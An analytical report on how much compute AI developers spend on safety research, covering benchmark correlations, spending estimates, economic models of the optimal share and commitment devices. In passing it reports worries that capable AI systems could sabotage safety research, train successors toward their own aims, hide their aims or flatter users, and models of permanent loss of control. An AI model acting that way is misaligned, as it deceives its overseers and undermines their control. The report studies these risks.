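Around half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability, and small changes in a test could greatly affect how closely it did so. The Brier score, a common measure of how well models judge their own uncertainty, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure without this reward had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

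The negative correlations are at least as important for a safety share. More capable models knew more about biological weapons and were more inclined to flatter their users. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater scale won't solve. They also wanted anyone who introduces a safety test to publish its correlation with capability.

Ren and colleagues' findings are about tests rather than the research a budget pays for. GPQA is a science exam, so better models do better on it. Researchers use it to find out whether weaker supervisors can get truthful answers from stronger models, and the exam's correlation with capability doesn't show whether the supervisors succeed. Ren and colleagues also acknowledged that a low correlation doesn't make a test a good measure of safety, since a test could be unrelated to both capability and safety.

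Ren and colleagues identified three reasons capability work gets labeled as safety research: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research. Calculating a safety share by adding up the budgets of teams with "safety" in their names would rely on this last assumption.

### What later studies found

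The basic result has held up on newer models. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them safety tests, and used 48 in their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. The overall findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

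One example is BBQ, a popular test of social bias. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model may fail because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

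Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that general ability didn't explain. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. This is consistent with the 2024 study, in which Ren and colleagues found that tests of moral *knowledge* correlated with capability but tests of moral *behaviour* did not.

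Even within one test, the way researchers calculate the score can change how closely it tracks general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of these tests, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. A score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the proportion of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. On R-Judge's official score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

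Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that what developers do affects how safe their models are. Mistral-Large and Amazon's Nova-Pro scored 44 and 46.9 percent on GPQA, but 0.24 and 0.75 for safety on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Greater capability can't explain a gap that large between models of about equal ability, and safety work is one plausible explanation.

To check whether a project belongs in the numerator, an auditor could apply its new technique to one copy of a model, leave an identical copy alone, and compare the two on safety and capability. If only capability improved, the project would not count. This check works for finished techniques, but a failed safety experiment is still safety research, and much research produces no technique to test.

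### Living with a rough definition

Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capability research crisply and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute classed as other research. Under their proposal, developers would publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects they had classed this way, so that outsiders could spot implausible labels. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked.

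A rough definition is good enough for many purposes. In the worked example, every method in the table puts the original company between 4 and 11 percent, so it is far short of a third by any of them. If a company uses the same imperfect definition every year, its figures will also show whether safety's share is rising or falling. Waiting for researchers to agree on a perfect definition would mean having no figures at all.

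But the definition matters more as a company gets closer to the target. After slowing down, the example company has a safety share of 11 to 54 percent, so it can pass or fail a one-third rule depending on which row an auditor picks. A regulator could settle the calculation by specifying the row in advance, but someone would still have to decide whether borderline projects count as safety.

The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent it all on capability research. It would require companies to publish the work instead of relying on a precise definition of safety research. As an alternative, it suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using the capability insights from its safety research in its best models, and that the required minimum change with the size of those gains.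 Auditors would still have to confirm that the work was safety research, but a project could qualify even if it was known to advance capabilities too.

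## The argument that developers spend too little on safety

The case for a minimum safety share has four premises:

1. Developers spend a small part of their resources on safety.
2. They will go on spending too little, because other people would bear most of the harm from an AI disaster and rivals can use any safety work a developer publishes.
3. More resources would make AI safer.
4. A required minimum is a reasonable way to increase the spending.

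Someone could accept the first three claims and still prefer another remedy, such as a legal limit on risk. But if extra resources wouldn't improve safety, it hardly matters how little developers spend.

### What developers spend now

Publication counts are the oldest evidence. The estimate of 1 to 3 percent that Bengio and colleagues used covers the whole field of AI, so it reflects university research as well as company research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at three companies' own output up to 2025: 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model estimated from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The share about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

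This method gives a short blog post the same weight as a two-year project. Product announcements also lower the safety share even if nobody has left the safety team, which may explain some of Anthropic's decline. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies keep some safety research to themselves, for example to avoid helping attackers. The counts are therefore better evidence of what companies publicize than of how they spend their research budgets.

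Headcounts are a closer measure of spending. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred, and called this a rough estimate. Any headcount depends on which job titles are included, and it leaves out spending on the chips those people use.

The most direct figure from a frontier developer comes from Anthropic, which says 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed the company's caveat that this share doesn't show its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Safety could account for a much larger share of Anthropic's staff or spending.

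Safety's share of all compute is lower still. By Gan's reading, 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 didn't go to paying customers. If all of that went to research, safety's 6 percent of research compute would be 4.4 percent of the total. The real figure was probably lower, because some of the 73 percent went to free users and internal use.

A small percentage can still be a lot of money. 4.4 percent of Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026 would be about $240 million. The US government's AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million in 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

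OpenAI has published a higher figure, but it covers safety monitoring rather than research. In August 2026 it said that new monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the monitors covered everything a developer did, they would take 20 units of every 120, or about 17 percent of all compute. A company could report that as its safety share without doing any safety research. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent doesn't measure actual spending either.

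Securities filings are more reliable, because companies face penalties for misleading investors, but they cover broader categories of spending. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI used the figures to compare the companies' research spending with the cost of training their released models, but this comparison does not show how much they spent on safety. Anthropic states in its filing that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may not keep a separate record of safety spending that an auditor could check.

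Outsiders are also losing other information they could use to make their own estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for some of their largest models.

The first premise is probably true of compute, at least at Anthropic. Safety's real share of compute there would be a third only if the company's labels missed more than four fifths of its safety compute. The evidence for the other developers is much weaker.

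### Why developers might spend too little

Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The project is worth $1 billion to the world, ten times its cost. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the project is worth at most $50 million to its shareholders, and a company that considers only its own finances will turn it down.

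Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. Courts often correct externalities by making companies pay for the damage they do, but they can't collect $10 trillion from a company worth $500 billion. In the worst disasters, executives and shareholders would die along with everyone else. This gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but they would still bear only a tiny part of the total loss.

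Publishing makes the problem worse, because a developer that publishes a safety technique has paid the whole cost of finding it and its rivals can use it for free. The AI Futures Project wants to use this effect by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with their required safety compute, so that they have little reason to use it for capability research. This requirement would also make useful safety research less profitable. The effect is weaker for safety than for most inventions, though, because a rival's disaster could hurt every developer, so each gains something when the others become safer.

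Giving chips to safety research can also slow a developer relative to its rivals. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company sells less computing than customers would buy, in order to keep chips for research. It must therefore value those chips at more than the revenue they would earn, partly because they help it stay ahead of rivals. A safety team that wants the same chips has to justify giving up that advantage as well as the revenue. Anthropic says its published measurements, including how it allocates compute, would probably change if developers agreed to slow down together.

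Companies also have selfish reasons to do safety research. Delaney and colleagues note that a good reputation attracts staff and customers, that regulators may require safety research, and that some of this research makes products more useful. Training on human feedback, the largest category among the company safety papers they reviewed, serves all these purposes. It makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to harm the company's reputation.

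Only one of the 80 papers was about deliberately building misbehaving models to study. Two were about systems that are safe by design, and none were about the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to become much more interested in any of these subjects. The second premise therefore holds for some kinds of safety research much better than for others. A company told to double its safety spending could put all the extra money into human feedback, which it already had good reason to fund.

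The publishing argument also applies to capability research. Rivals copy new training methods too, and customers gain more from a better model than they pay for it, so developers may also spend too little on capability research. If both are underfunded, the argument supports a higher safety *share* only if the shortfall is larger for safety.

The danger of catastrophe could make the shortfall in safety spending larger, but only if catastrophe is likely enough. If the $100 million project lowered the chance of disaster by one in ten million instead of one in 10,000, it would be worth only $1 million to the world, and the company would be right to refuse to fund it. Much of the disagreement about safety spending is about how likely catastrophe is.

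### Whether more resources would buy more safety

A shortage of chips, people or ideas worth testing can hold back a safety team. The AI Futures Project says that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments done in advance or for supervising a model while it runs. Anthropic's caveat about its 6 percent suggests that most safety projects need much less.

Raising safety's share of research compute from 6 percent to a third would give safety researchers about 5.6 times as many chips. With the same staff, safety progress would a little more than double, as roughly estimated from Greenblatt's formula relating AI progress to labour and compute. To make 5.6 times as much progress, the developer would also need 5.6 times as many safety researchers.

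Gan assumes instead that half of the current rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent would then speed up learning by 50 percent. Neither formula comes from measurements of safety research. Both imply that more chips would speed up learning, but by much less than the increase in chips.

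The speed of the increase also matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. If a developer growing that fast also raised its safety share from 6 percent to a third within a year, its safety teams would have to find good uses for about 22 times as much compute.

Some safety researchers could quickly find uses for more compute, for example by repeating experiments on larger models. A developer could also transfer some of its capability researchers, who already know how to run large experiments. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies could donate the compute they are required to devote to safety to outside non-profits, which would help if skilled people outside the companies lack chips.

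Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is safe, and a bigger budget may not change that soon. Delaney and colleagues respond that because funders are bad at predicting which research will succeed, funders should often back projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. This is a good reason to spend something on neglected approaches, but a weaker reason to expect a third of the budget to produce much more than a sixth would.

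Automated research is already easing the shortage of people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects such systems to do safety research too. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the AI development work that Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

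As AI labour becomes plentiful, chips become the main constraint, because both the automated researchers and their experiments run on them. In Greenblatt's formula, five times as much labour makes each extra chip about 2.4 times as productive. Automation therefore strengthens the case for measuring the safety share in compute and makes a share of staff less meaningful.

Researchers disagree about how much automation has sped up AI development. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic had bought. Outsiders can't easily settle the question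 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Estimates also differ on how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, and puts the AI Futures Project's equivalent figure at about eight times.

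All these estimates are about AI development in general, and safety research may gain less. An AI agent can test a thousand versions of a misuse filter against a fixed set of attacks, but it can't as easily check whether a model is hiding its aims, because nobody has a reliable test for that. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so good judgement may remain scarce after routine labour becomes plentiful.

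Automation also speeds up capability research, so safety doesn't catch up unless a developer gives it a larger share of the automated labour. Automated safety researchers would also need supervision. The AI Futures Project worries that capable AI systems could sabotage research and train the next model to serve their own aims.

### Whether safer models would lead to more risk

Delaney and colleagues mention that support for safety research might increase large-scale risks. This could happen through *risk compensation*, where people who feel better protected take more chances, like drivers who go faster because they have better brakes. A developer with better safety methods might release more powerful models, or release them sooner.

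A small model shows when this would cancel out the benefit. Suppose a developer chooses a capability level *a* for its next AI model. The probability of disaster is *a*²/*K*, where *K* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the developer would lose *L* in a disaster. It picks the *a* that maximizes its benefit minus its expected loss, *L* × *a*²/*K*. Doubling *K* would halve the risk if *a* stayed the same, but it would also make a higher *a* worth the danger.

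| How the developer's benefit depends on capability | Capability after *K* doubles | Risk after *K* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to *a* | Doubles | Doubles |
| Grows with the logarithm of *a* | Rises by 41% | Unchanged |
| Levels off (a constant minus a multiple of 1/*a*) | Rises by 26% | Falls by 21% |
| Makes no difference, because chips or laws fix *a* | Unchanged | Halves |

The developer judges itself better off in all four cases. In the first, everyone else faces twice the risk, because the developer counts only its own loss. The objection is therefore strongest where the externality is large and extra capability keeps bringing benefits.

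It also requires that developers are holding back now because of the danger. If they already move as fast as their chips allow, better safety methods can't make them go faster, and the last row applies. There is some evidence of restraint. Gan notes that Anthropic's filing describes delaying releases and initially limiting who could use new models so that safety measures could keep up. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. If safety research had been further along, both companies might have moved sooner.

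Risk compensation also depends on where the developer gets the chips for its safety share. If it takes them from capability research, it has less compute to raise *a*, which works against risk compensation. Taking them from customers instead doesn't slow capability research.

A legal limit on risk would also contain the problem. The AI Futures Project wants governments to eventually cap the risk that each company may run. A company with a strong safety case could then move faster, but only until it reached the cap. Society would get the benefits of AI sooner, and as long as assessors could measure the risk, better safety research couldn't push it above the level the government had accepted.

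Risk compensation means that spending more on safety can't guarantee lower risk while developers remain free to decide what to do with the results, but it doesn't show that safety research is useless.

### The case for a crude minimum

The usual remedies for an externality are to make the company pay for the harm or to tax the activity. Making the company pay after a catastrophe fails if it can't afford the damages or if no one survives to collect them. Gan cites work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A minimum share would apply to every developer, whatever it believed about the risk. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, who signed the one-third call, told Oxford that a third "should be the minimum".

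One objection is that no single percentage suits every company. If a good safety programme needs 30,000 chips, a developer with 100,000 chips would use 30 percent of its compute on it, and one with a million would use 3 percent. The larger developer probably has the more dangerous models and so needs the larger programme, but there's no reason to think the need grows in exact proportion to the number of chips. Five companies that each spend a third may also repeat one another's work.

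The right share also changes over time. The AI Futures Project proposes fixed compute shares but says that a slowdown based on them is worse than well-run safety cases. Limiting capability research to a constant percentage would gain most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research. If a company catches its model trying to corrupt its successor, it should withdraw the model, which a spending rule doesn't require.

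The group argues that fixed shares would achieve something even if governments ran them badly, whereas risk assessments depend on the judgement of assessors whom companies will put under pressure. A government could also abuse its power over those assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a single percentage that applied to every company. Risk limits also reward companies for keeping danger low now, and may do little to support research that takes years to produce results. A minimum share could fund that research.

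The group's suggested starting point, 5 percent of all compute, is slightly above 4.4 percent, the likely upper estimate of Anthropic's share based on its figures. It would therefore change little at Anthropic apart from requiring the company to publish the work. Starting there would be an easy way to test whether the rule works, but 5 percent is far less than the scientists asked for in 2023. Companies already above a low minimum might also treat it as enough and cut back.

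The AI Futures Project observes that a high enough safety minimum would by itself slow frontier AI development. People who want a slowdown can therefore support a one-third minimum even if they expect the extra research to find little. People who only want better safety research have to believe that developers could use a third well, and there is little evidence that they could. They have a stronger case for a smaller increase, because the first extra chips can go to the best projects and to researchers already on staff.

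## What economic models say about the right share

Economists have begun to calculate how much safety research is worth, using equations that compare its benefits with what people give up for it. Gan's model of a single developer comes closest to testing a fixed share. Other economists have modelled races between developers or the amount a whole country should spend.

### Gan's model of one developer

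The model covers a period in which AI speeds up its own development. It begins when AI models can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Capability, written *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. With the starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, the developer reaches the end of the period in 18 months. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

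Capability grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^0.5

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the fraction used for capability research. The productivity of that research, φ(*F*), rises tenfold over the period because better models help to build their successors. Progress scales with the square root of research compute, so halving that compute slows progress by 29 percent. A developer that halved *x* would finish 4.1 months late, or 7.5 months late if its total compute were not growing.

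Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

The term *h* is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and it builds up month by month. The term *k* is the danger of training a stronger model, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slower development therefore adds months of exposure to *h*, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.

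If the safety share is *s*, knowledge grows by 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05)] a month. A year at a 5 percent share adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period. At the starting split, *H* is about 1.39, which corresponds to the assumed 75 percent probability.

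A regulator then chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The split also may not delay the developer by more than 12 months in reaching any level of capability, since a rival might overtake it.

### What the limits allow

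Suppose all the extra compute for safety comes from customers. The value of their services varies with the square root of their share, so an 11.5 percent loss of value means their share falls from 45 percent of compute to 45 × (1 − 0.115)², or 35.2 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, and the remaining 14.8 percent goes to safety. If the developer holds safety at that share throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 58 percent.

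The 14.8 percent figure follows from the customers' starting share and an 11.5 percent limit that Gan chose as a policy setting. It doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so the regulator would pick the same share if the starting risk were 25 percent. The figure therefore shows how much safety research a given sacrifice by customers would allow, not how much the danger warrants.

A share that changes over time does better at the same cost to customers:

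| Safety share of all compute | Risk if it starts at 75% | Risk if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% until *F* reaches 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Above a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

These risks follow from assumptions, and Gan presents them that way. Besides the 75 percent, he assumed that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk to 40 percent. No experiment supports that figure. If a pause would cut the risk only to 50 percent, the constant share would leave it at 63 percent instead of 58.

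### Why early spending is worth more

The best schedule Gan found lowers the safety share step by step until *F* reaches 0.5, around month 15, and then keeps it at 5 percent. A larger early share helps partly because a technique discovered in the second month lowers the hazard in every later month, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. Each percentage point of compute used for safety also takes less from customers early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models.

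Gan's assumption that learning depends on the safety share of compute, regardless of the number of chips, is one of two that favour early spending. It means researchers learn as much from 5 percent of compute in the first month as in the last, when 5 percent is eight times as many chips. If the part of learning that needs compute instead grew with the square root of the number of chips, growth in compute would no longer favour early spending.

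Gan also assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. Waiting could be the better choice if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period. If AI systems came to help safety research as much as he assumes they help capability research, the case for starting with a high safety share could disappear.

In this model, a constant share provides too little safety research at the beginning and too much at the end. A minimum share is less harmful because a developer can exceed it early. But a minimum of a third would prevent the developer from returning to 5 percent once it had most of the useful knowledge.

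### Who should give up the compute

A chip moved to safety research produces the same knowledge whether it came from customers or from capability research. But taking a percentage point of compute from capability research also delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, which gives knowledge longer to build up. As a result, a percentage point taken from capability research lowers the hazard 25 percent more than one taken from customers. The delay also makes customers wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

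If customers can use all the released chips at once, their share of compute jumps to 95 percent when the period ends, so they lose a lot of service from a delay. Taking compute from customers then cuts the hazard by 0.084 per unit of customer services lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research, so the compute should come from customers. If customers can't use the released chips, perhaps because the developer built them for training, they lose much less from a delay, and the figure for capability research rises to 0.111. The best constant split is then 40.7 percent for capability research, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, which lowers the risk to 54.8 percent and causes a delay of 1.2 months. Taking compute from capability research is better if customers can use less than 63.5 percent of compute after the period ends, and taking it from customers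 is better if they can use more.

If capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, it should give some up in any case, because each point it loses then causes less delay. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's recent compute spending went to uses other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should fund more safety research by slowing its capability work, though its true research share may be below 64 percent. Capability research should also give up compute if a regulator wants a much larger safety share. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of their services, taking more compute from them loses more value than taking it from capability research, even if customers could use every released chip.

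### Committing before anyone knows what works

A pledge or a law has to set its share in advance, so Gan looked for one constant split to use across 13 versions of how safety research might work. For each version, he calculated the *regret*, meaning how much lower the risk would have been if the regulator had known which version was true. He chose the split with the smallest worst-case regret. Under the 11.5 percent limit on lost services, and with customers able to use the released chips, that split gives safety 14.5 percent.

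In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the best split chosen with full knowledge was never more than 0.28 percentage points safer than this commitment, even with looser limits on lost services. A regulator who doesn't know how well safety research works can still name a share, because the limit on lost services determines which shares are allowed, and more safety research is better in nearly every version.

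Small regret doesn't mean small risk:

| How safety research works | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| As first assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Learning depends on the number of chips | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% |
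| The danger continues after the period | 99.98% | 99.3% |

Nearly tripling the safety share lowers the risk by 24 points in one version of the model and by about one point in others. The case for any large share depends on how productive safety research is.

Capability spillovers affect the choice of share more than productivity does. Gan tests the AI Futures Project's spillover rate, at which safety research advances capability a fifth as much as capability research does. Customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research, and the 14.5 percent share would have a regret of up to 5.9 points. This result is contrary to the usual worry that spillovers make safety research less valuable. It assumes that getting models earlier benefits customers and that safety research is productive enough to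 outweigh the faster pace.

### When rivals respond

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the same model from a single developer to three competing developers, each of which chooses its own pace. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

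If the three developers followed a common rule, they would accept another month of delay as long as it lowered *H* by at least 0.0025. A racing developer requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and it could lose the prize by slowing down.

When a rule makes all three developers put 25 percent of their compute into safety research, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave no compute for serving customers. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. By the equations for a single developer, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, so the faster race undoes about a quarter of the benefit. Real developers would probably react less strongly because, unlike the developers in this model, they need revenue from customers during the race.

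In this model, a modest common limit on capability research lowers the risk more than a fivefold increase in safety research does. With safety research still at 5 percent and a delay of at most 12 months, the limit brings the risk down to 47 percent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) leaves customers out of its model. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. A minimum safety share would work well in this setting because it would also cap the share spent on speed. In the three-developer model, by contrast, a developer can meet the minimum by cutting a third use of resources instead of speed.

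In economic modeling of AI competition, each firm gives a smaller share to safety as more firms compete. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, since a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner but make it safer only when there are few firms. These results support a rule for the whole industry over separate promises from each company, though they don't show what the percentage should be.

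One company's promise might still influence the others. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough compared with what a developer keeps if it doesn't win, and otherwise they speed up.

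### Whether a constant share can keep up

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Each developer's results depend on *P*, its compute for performance, and *R*, its compute for safety:

performance = *B* × *P*^β

safety = *A* × *R*^α × performance^(−θ)

The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is. "Safety" here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 10 percent chance of disaster. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

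If a developer keeps its safety share constant while its compute grows *c*-fold, its safety, measured as the odds of avoiding disaster, is multiplied by *c*^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, quadrupling compute raises those odds from 9 to one to 12.7 to one. When θ is 2, it lowers them to 4.5 to one, so the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 18 percent even though the developer still spends the same share on safety.

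In this harder case, a developer that quadruples its performance compute needs 16 times as much safety compute to stay at nine to one. If it began with one unit for safety and ten for performance, it would then need 16 and 40, so its safety share would have to rise from 9 to 29 percent. The model therefore supports a constant share only if safety doesn't become much harder as AI improves. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does.

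The same exponents determine how the price of compute affects safety. When developers are alike, a higher price makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β and more likely if θ is smaller. A small subsidy to one developer can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one can make disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer has compute to spare for safety.

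*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. The model does not include a safety share. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing at full speed remains an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by slowing down alone. A higher safety share might therefore speed up safety research without ending the race.

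### What a whole country should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the cost of reducing the risk with the value of the lives that would be saved. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

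If *g* is the fraction of GDP spent on reducing the risk, the best amount satisfies

*g*/(1 − *g*) = η × δ × *v*

where δ is the risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with deliberately low values for η and δ, which give 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

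In his full calculation, effectiveness changes with the amount spent. He assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which spending could eliminate, and supposes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different amounts:

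| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective research can call for less spending, because a smaller amount achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Jones also tried ten million random combinations of assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and spending at least 1 percent was justified in about 65 percent of the combinations. In a third of them the best amount was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

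One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about seven times Anthropic's total annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Jones is right about effectiveness, a third of the developers' research budgets would be far too little, and governments would have to provide most of the money. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. But his figures for effectiveness are guesses, and his calculation doesn't divide the spending between governments and companies, so it can't determine what share a developer should spend on safety.

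### Where one third would fall

None of these economists derives one third as the right share. Gan doesn't test the figure either, but his equations for a single developer make it possible to work out what it would do:

| Rule and source of the compute | Safety / capability / customers | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research compute, taken from customers | 25 / 50 / 25 | 46% | 25% of customer services |
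| A third of research compute, taken from capability research | 18 / 37 / 45 | 47% | 1.8 months' delay |
| A third of all compute, taken from customers | 33 / 50 / 17 | 39% | 39% of customer services |

The best constant share is a third of research compute if the regulator is willing to take up to about a quarter of customers' services and customers can use the released chips afterwards. If the regulator can take only 11.5 percent of services, the best share is 23 percent, and if it can take more than a quarter, the best share is above a third. The benefit shrinks as the share grows. The first ten percentage points of all compute added to safety lower the risk by about 17 points, and the next ten by about 12.

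To choose among those limits, a regulator would have to decide how much a lower risk of catastrophe is worth to the customers who lose services to achieve it. That decision depends heavily on the assumed starting risk. Raising the share from 14.8 to 25 percent of all compute deprives customers of the same services whatever the starting risk, but it lowers the risk by about 12 percentage points if the risk starts at 75 percent and by less than 2 if it starts at 10 percent.

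## What makes a pledge binding

A company can sincerely promise a third of its research spending to safety and regret it a year later if a rival is ahead and chips are scarce. Economists call an arrangement that penalizes going back on a plan a *commitment device*.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan today can look unattractive later, even if nothing unexpected happens. A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, and builders who foresee this build anyway. Kydland and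 Prescott therefore favoured rules that take a long time to change.

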